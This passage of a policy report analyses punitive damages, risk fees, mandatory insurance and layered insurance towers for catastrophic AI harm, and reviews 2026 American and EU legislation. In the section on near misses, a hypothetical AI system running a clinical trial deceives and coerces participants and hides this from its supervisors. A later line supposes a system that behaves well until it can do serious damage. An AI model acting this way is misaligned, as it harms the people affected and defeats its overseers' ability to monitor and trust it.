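Even if the experts were honest, the agency would have to combine estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and Trout does not specify how. The table applies four possible rules to the same 100 answers.

| Rule | Combined probability | Fee |
|---|---|---|
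| Median answer | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 25,000 | $40 million |
| Simple average | About 1 in 3,300 | $307 million |
| Answer with the highest truth-serum score | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |

If every expert is equally credible, the simple average is the best estimate of the expected harm. But 30 of the experts account for $300 million of the $307 million fee, and replacing ten of them with experts who give much lower estimates would cut it by $99 million, so developers and their critics would fight over who sits on the panel.

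Weil supports taxes on carbon but doubts that a tax on AI risk would work. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whereas two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also lists measurement as a difficulty, along with harm to innovation and leakage, which is activity moving somewhere the tax does not apply. A carbon tax is also easier to defend politically because it is charged on emissions that have happened. Developers would be paying hundreds of millions of dollars because of a survey about a disaster that had not happened, and each year without one would make the fee harder to defend.

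### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes waiting until an AI system has done some harm, then making its developer pay for the much greater harm it risked. Courts already award punitive damages, which are payments beyond a victim's own loss, but mostly for malicious or reckless behaviour. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue.

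The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and its developer could not have been confident beforehand that it would do so only in minor ways. Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The developer would pay $10 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. Weil's version of the example assumes a 0.2% chance, which raises the punitive damages to $2 billion.

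If several groups of victims sue, they have to share the punitive damages. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil calculates one plaintiff's share, S, as

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, which is $100 million here. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all compensable harm.

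Suppose the clinical trial did only $5 million of harm and the same system did another $5 million through arithmetic mistakes. Halving the risk of deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, so E<sub>P</sub> is 1 for the trial participants. Halving the arithmetic mistakes would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, so E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2 for those victims. The participants would receive about $83 million in punitive damages and the other victims about $17 million. If damages didn't depend on E<sub>P</sub>, a developer might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges that danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and therefore wants the formula to give E<sub>P</sub> a lot of weight.

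### Obstacles in court

American courts could not easily adopt this plan. Weil knows of no precedent for damages based on harm that never happened, and concedes that courts could not drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for AI alone. A legislature could, but the Constitution would still limit the awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages far above nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. The $100 million award is ten times the compensation and might survive, but Weil's $2 billion award is 200 times the compensation and probably would not. Weil thinks a statute that warned developers in advance would help.

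Legislators are mostly working on harm that has already happened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable once a model had caused 100 deaths, more than $1 billion of property damage or similarly serious harm. The clinical trial would not meet that threshold. An Illinois bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over harm on that scale if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the Illinois bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

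Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities. Weil suggests that specialists test the system and estimate, for each way it might cause a catastrophe, how likely it is to be capable of doing so and how likely it would be to do so if it were capable. Opposing experts would argue over the results, as they do in other technical cases. The jury would have to judge what the developer should have known at release, without being swayed by the accident that followed.

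Weil told Filan that juries need not be accurate in every case, provided they are not biased on average. That is hard to achieve when estimates differ by factors of ten. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000, but half of all juries put it at 1 in 1,000 and award $1 billion, while the other half put it at 1 in 100,000 and award $10 million. The average award would be $505 million, about five times the correct $100 million. Trout adds that when results vary this much, a developer might find spending on good lawyers a more reliable investment than spending on safety.

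### When no near miss comes first

The $100 million award gives the developer the right incentive only if the developer expects one near miss per model it releases. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the award costs the developer $10 million on average, so the court would have to award $1 billion to have the same effect. Weil's formula allows for this if C<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected at release. But Weil also suggests estimating C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at $100 million.

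The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be:

| Near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe | Damages needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 200 | $5 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion |

If there were fewer than 200 near misses per catastrophe, a developer with $5 billion could not pay the punitive damages, which are meant to address losses too large for developers to pay. Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that ten near misses per catastrophe would probably be too few.

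California's attorney general counts 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, so near misses involving misbehaving agents seem not to be especially rare. Other dangers may come with less warning. A capable system might behave well until it could do serious damage, and the first successful attack with an AI-designed pathogen could itself be a catastrophe.

The threat of damages also deters a developer only if it believes it will face such a case. Weil accepts that some people who run AI companies do not really believe in existential risk, so the threat would worry them less. Weil would therefore require insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to accept the risk first. Lawmakers in some states, including California and New York, would also have to change rules that bar insurance from covering punitive damages. Trout's fee does not depend on belief in the risk, because a developer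 has to pay it whatever its leaders think.

### Rules instead of prices

A regulator could also act before a catastrophe by requiring particular precautions or by deciding which models a developer may release. Weil objects that regulators would need to know how large the risk is and what to do about it, while a developer facing the right price for the risk could work out the precautions for itself. The developer might wait six months for better safety tools, for example, which few regulations would require. Weil also expects juries to be better informed than regulators, because they would decide after a system has failed in a particular way.

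Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance will make AI much safer, but they agree that regulators struggle to know which safeguards work. They favour compulsory reporting of risks and incidents, which would at least produce better data. That data would also help Trout's survey and Weil's juries.

Regulators do not always need to know the chance of a catastrophe, though. The $50 million safety programme from earlier sections saves society $100 million a year by halving the risk of a $20 billion accident. A regulator could require it for that reason alone, even if experts' estimates of the chance of a worse accident differed by a factor of 100. The fee and the damages matter more for precautions that only the risk of a much larger disaster would justify, such as delaying a profitable model for a year.

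Rules look stronger again for the worst outcomes. At $10 million for each of eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, not counting future generations. Punitive damages of that size would bankrupt most developers and go mostly unpaid. A fee of $80 billion would stop most of them from training the model, and a regulator could stop them directly by refusing a licence. Weil would consider government approval, like that for new drugs, if near misses turned out to be unlikely.

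## Combining the layers and requiring developers to buy them

Each structure described so far would pay for only part of a $20 billion loss, so several proposals combine them. In April 2025 Stetler suggested three tiers: frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, the industry would run a shared pool for recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. The plan is modeled on crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice cover, as well as the nuclear and terrorism schemes. Stetler would make safety practices a condition of cover, and hopes to avoid a licensing system that depends on predicting which AI models are dangerous.

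Because Stetler's pool pays only for recurring losses, the federal tier might have to start very low. If private insurers sold $500 million of cover, about the most that Trout expects, taxpayers would owe $19.5 billion of a $20 billion loss. AIUC's hypothetical tower, published in July 2026, gives the industry a larger share of the loss. Developers would insure one another through a mutual, with some help from insurers and catastrophe bonds, and the government would pay only above that. In return, the government could charge premiums and require security measures. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could produce, from classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

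### Three losses in one tower

The tower below covers one of the five imaginary developers. All the figures are illustrative, including the payment times.

| Layer | $1 billion loss | $20 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion: the developer | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Within weeks, if it has cash set aside |
| Next $5 billion: a mutual of all five developers | – | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion within weeks, the rest within a year |
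| Next $5 billion: catastrophe bonds | – | $5 billion | $5 billion | Weeks after a measured trigger, or years if a court must rule first |
| From $11 billion to $100 billion: the government | – | $9 billion | $89 billion | Months, after an official certifies the event |
| Unpaid | – | – | $900 billion | Only if Congress acts |

Of the mutual's $5 billion, it holds $1 billion in reserve and collects the other $4 billion from its members after an accident. The five developers contribute equally, so one that causes a $20 billion loss pays its own $1 billion plus a fifth of the mutual's $5 billion, or $2 billion in total. Victims could receive $2 billion within weeks, or $7 billion if the bonds paid quickly.

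After a $1 trillion loss, victims would receive ten cents for each dollar of harm. They could still sue the developer, but a developer that started with $5 billion would have only $3 billion left. Congress could afford to pay the remaining $900 billion, which is a little under a fifth of a year's federal revenue, but victims would have to wait for it to decide, and its decision might depend on who they were.

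The bonds are the least realistic part of this tower. If the five developers each sponsored $5 billion in bonds, the total would be $25 billion, more than a third of today's catastrophe bond market, but Reti and Weil's optimistic forecast for AI bonds is $3 billion to $5 billion. Without the bonds, either the mutual's layer would have to double or the government's layer would have to start at $6 billion.

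A shared flaw would also strain the mutual. If it caused a $20 billion loss at every developer, each would owe $1 billion for its own accident and $5 billion to the mutual. If each developer had only $5 billion, their combined shortfall would be $5 billion.

### Who should pay first

A developer's own money belongs at the bottom of the tower because small accidents are more common than large ones. Suppose that each developer also has a 4% yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. If it pays the first $1 billion of any loss, it expects to pay $50 million a year. If it pays the last $1 billion of a $20 billion loss, it expects to pay only $10 million a year, and it pays nothing for a $2 billion accident beyond any rise in its premiums. The government's $9 billion share has an expected cost of $90 million a year at the top of the tower and $170 million at the bottom.

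It makes sense for the mutual to pay next, since its members can investigate an accident and make one another fix the cause. Bond investors can't do that, so they should pay less often.

Even in the right order, the layers reduce what a developer's owners have at stake. Without the tower, the owners of a $5 billion developer would lose all $5 billion in a $20 billion accident. With it, they would lose $2 billion. Whether the developer still runs the $50 million programme that halves its 1% risk depends on how the other payers set their prices:

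| Layer | Yearly saving if prices ignore the developer's risk | Yearly saving if prices follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| Mutual | $5 million | $25 million |
| Bonds | – | At least $25 million |
| Government | – | $45 million |
| Total | $10 million | At least $100 million |

The programme would save this developer $25 million if it had no cover. Buying the tower at flat prices reduces that saving, and so gives the developer less reason to be careful. But if the prices of the mutual and bond layers both follow risk, the developer saves at least $55 million even when the government charges nothing for its layer, and the programme just pays for itself.

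### Gaps between the layers

Stacked contracts can leave gaps where one stops and the next begins. Suppose the developer has its $20 billion accident but the event does not meet the bonds' trigger. If the government's layer starts once the harm reaches $11 billion, victims receive $15 billion, which is everything except the bonds' $5 billion. If it starts only after the layers below have paid $11 billion, the government owes nothing because those layers have paid only $6 billion, and victims go without the other $14 billion.

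Lawmakers could prevent the second outcome by measuring harm instead of payments. They could also have the government pay the bonds' share whenever the trigger fails. If the trigger failed in a fifth of catastrophes, this promise would cost an expected $10 million a year per developer.

Another gap can open if the layers cover claims over different periods. An occurrence policy covers accidents that happen during its term, however late the claims arrive, while a claims-made policy covers only claims made during its term. Suppose the mutual sells occurrence cover and the bonds mature after three years. If a model does harm in the third year and nobody traces it to the developer until the fifth, the mutual still owes $5 billion, but the bond investors already have their money back. Nuclear treaties limit how long after an accident victims can claim, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.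 Such limits make it easier to line up the layers, but they exclude people whose injuries appear too late.

A developer might also be unable to pay its own $1 billion. If the law made the other four developers split that amount equally, each would owe another $250 million. In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman bases such a rule on the state associations that pay an insurer's customers when the insurer fails.

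### Why developers would not buy the tower unasked

If the bonds cost four times their expected loss and each other layer costs exactly its expected loss, the tower costs a developer $350 million a year on average, including what it expects to pay from its own $1 billion. Without the tower, a developer with $5 billion expects to pay $50 million a year, and one able to pay for the whole accident expects to pay $200 million. Even with a free government layer, the tower would cost $260 million, so neither developer would save money by buying it. The richer developer might still pay extra to avoid a sudden $20 billion bill.

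Customers are also unlikely to insist that developers buy coverage, because most of the harm would fall on other people. In AI Frontiers, Weil gives this as a reason to make liability insurance compulsory, as nearly every American state does for car owners.

Requiring developers to buy insurance could also improve the insurance. In the 2024 paper on nuclear liability, Trout argued that a requirement would stop safer developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with the riskier ones. Trout later added that insurers would worry less about making a customer so safe that it stopped buying cover.

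### Trout's mandate

Trout's 2025 paper compares two ways of writing such a law.

| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and firms that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | None for infrastructure failures, weapons of mass destruction or system-wide failures of AI agents |
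| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a captive | Insurers with a strong rating, but no pure captives |

Trout expects the first law to change little. Specialist insurers would compete for the business and exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and some would underprice their policies to gain customers and claims data. The second law would force an insurer to study those catastrophes before any claims arrived. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the law by holding enough assets, since nobody outside the company would then have a reason to check its work.

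Insurers probably would not sell this much cover willingly, so Trout proposes threatening the developers with a joint underwriting association if they do not form a mutual. In such an association, several insurers, with regulators' approval, share a risk that the ordinary market will not take. If ten insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, none could lose more than $200 million on it. Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers as a case in which a government pushed insurers to offer cover this way.

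Insurers mentioned prices of 6% to 10% of the limit to Trout for smaller policies. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If a joint underwriting association halved the premium for a developer that had halved its risk, the developer would save at least $60 million, enough to pay for the $50 million programme. A mutual would return most of the excess premium to its members, so with perfect risk rating the saving might be only $10 million. That would be too little to pay for the programme, so the mutual would have to make it a condition of cover.

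Trout also proposes that the insurer search systematically for threats that nobody has priced. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily on business interruption policies. Trout concludes that insurers price uncertain risks reasonably well once they have noticed them.

### Small developers, open models and firms abroad

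A flat requirement for $2 billion of cover could drive small developers out of the market. Trout would apply it only to frontier developers, and suggests that the amount could scale with activity if the requirement were extended to smaller companies. A company with a tenth of a frontier developer's activity might then need $200 million of cover. But a small developer could release a model capable of causing a $20 billion catastrophe, so cover based on activity may be too low.

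Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to insure. Weil says in AI Frontiers that an insurer would reassess a developer that began publishing a model's weights instead of selling access. The insurer could charge more or refuse cover, but after publication neither it nor the developer could withdraw the model or monitor its users. The danger would also outlast an annual policy. If a published model had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss, ten years of cover would cost about $190 million before any charge for capital. A company that gives its model away may have no income from it to pay the premiums.

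A law could reach many foreign developers by making insurance a condition of selling to American customers. Many countries already have a similar rule for shipping and refuse to let a ship dock without liability cover, whatever flag it flies. That rule works because the ship has to come into port. The insurance requirement would not reach a foreign company that posts its model weights online and sells nothing in the United States, and a criminal could still download the weights from another country.

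### One insurer for the whole industry

Trout's law would almost certainly give one insurer a monopoly. Trout sees this as an advantage because no rival could take customers that the insurer had paid to make safer. Trout also cites research, including a study of Swiss housing insurance, finding that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

Weil relies on competition to keep premiums accurate, since an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. This works for frequent losses, but an insurer could undercharge for catastrophes for years without finding out. If it covered all five imaginary developers at half the right price, it would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a claim, assuming their accidents were independent. Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, and would require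 insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

For catastrophes, then, Trout's argument for a single insurer is the stronger one. But that insurer's mistakes would affect every developer, and a developer it treated unfairly could not go elsewhere. Regulators would have to review its prices and hear appeals from developers it refused to insure.

The insurer might also lobby to limit developers' liability, which would reduce its claims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced them. The study is only mildly reassuring, because a monopoly insurer owned by the AI developers would have richer backers than those insurers had and a more concentrated interest in limiting liability.

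### If nobody offers cover

If the law required cover that nobody sold, frontier developers would have to stop work. Trout calls this "a pyrrhic victory". Weil is less worried, and argues that the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium. This argument is reasonable when the premium reflects the danger, but much less so when insurers refuse cover because they cannot estimate the danger, since careful developers would then have to stop along with careless ones.

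A joint underwriting association solves this problem only if its price is affordable. Requiring insurers to offer a $2 billion policy would mean little if they could charge $1 billion a year for it. Lawmakers could delay the requirement until an insurer was ready, or have the government temporarily sell the coverage at a price based on risk. Delaying the requirement would give developers a reason to put off forming a mutual, unless the law set a date for the joint underwriting association to take over.

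### What American and European law requires

No known law in the United States or the European Union requires frontier developers to prove that they could pay for a catastrophe. The main American bills of late 2026 would instead require developers to assess and report their risks.

Sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require published safety plans, annual audits and incident reports, and would allow emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to check how well they control catastrophic risk. Most violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, but the summary includes no duty to carry insurance or show proof of funds.

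Weil thinks Congress could add one by amendment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already has a suitable category, "very large" developers, which are those that have earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Limiting the duty to them would spare small companies.

Combining the insurer with the checker, as Weil wants, would take more rewriting of the bill. It requires licensed checkers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which a mutual owned by developers could hardly do. It also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Weil, however, wants insurers to do the checking because they have money at stake. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products, for the same reason when it began in 1894.

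Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, resembles the FRONTIER Act in relying on tests and outside evaluators. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the government would first have to persuade a federal court, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Neither article mentions compulsory insurance.

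Other federal proposals concern liability. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat has proposed a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Trump administration also supports using liability to enforce AI safety, which Eastland (2026) expects to cause conflict over who pays, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Easier lawsuits would give rich developers more reason to buy cover, but they would not help victims collect from a developer that had run out of money.

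Illinois and New York have enacted frontier AI safety laws, and Virginia has passed a measure on independent checkers, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that match developers' existing practices have become law. An insurance mandate would be a larger step than these modest laws. The FRONTIER Act might leave room for one, because it overrides new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports but doesn't mention insurance. However, a developer could argue that an insurer's compulsory inspections count as audits.

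The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to carry insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission left this requirement out of the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and has since withdrawn.
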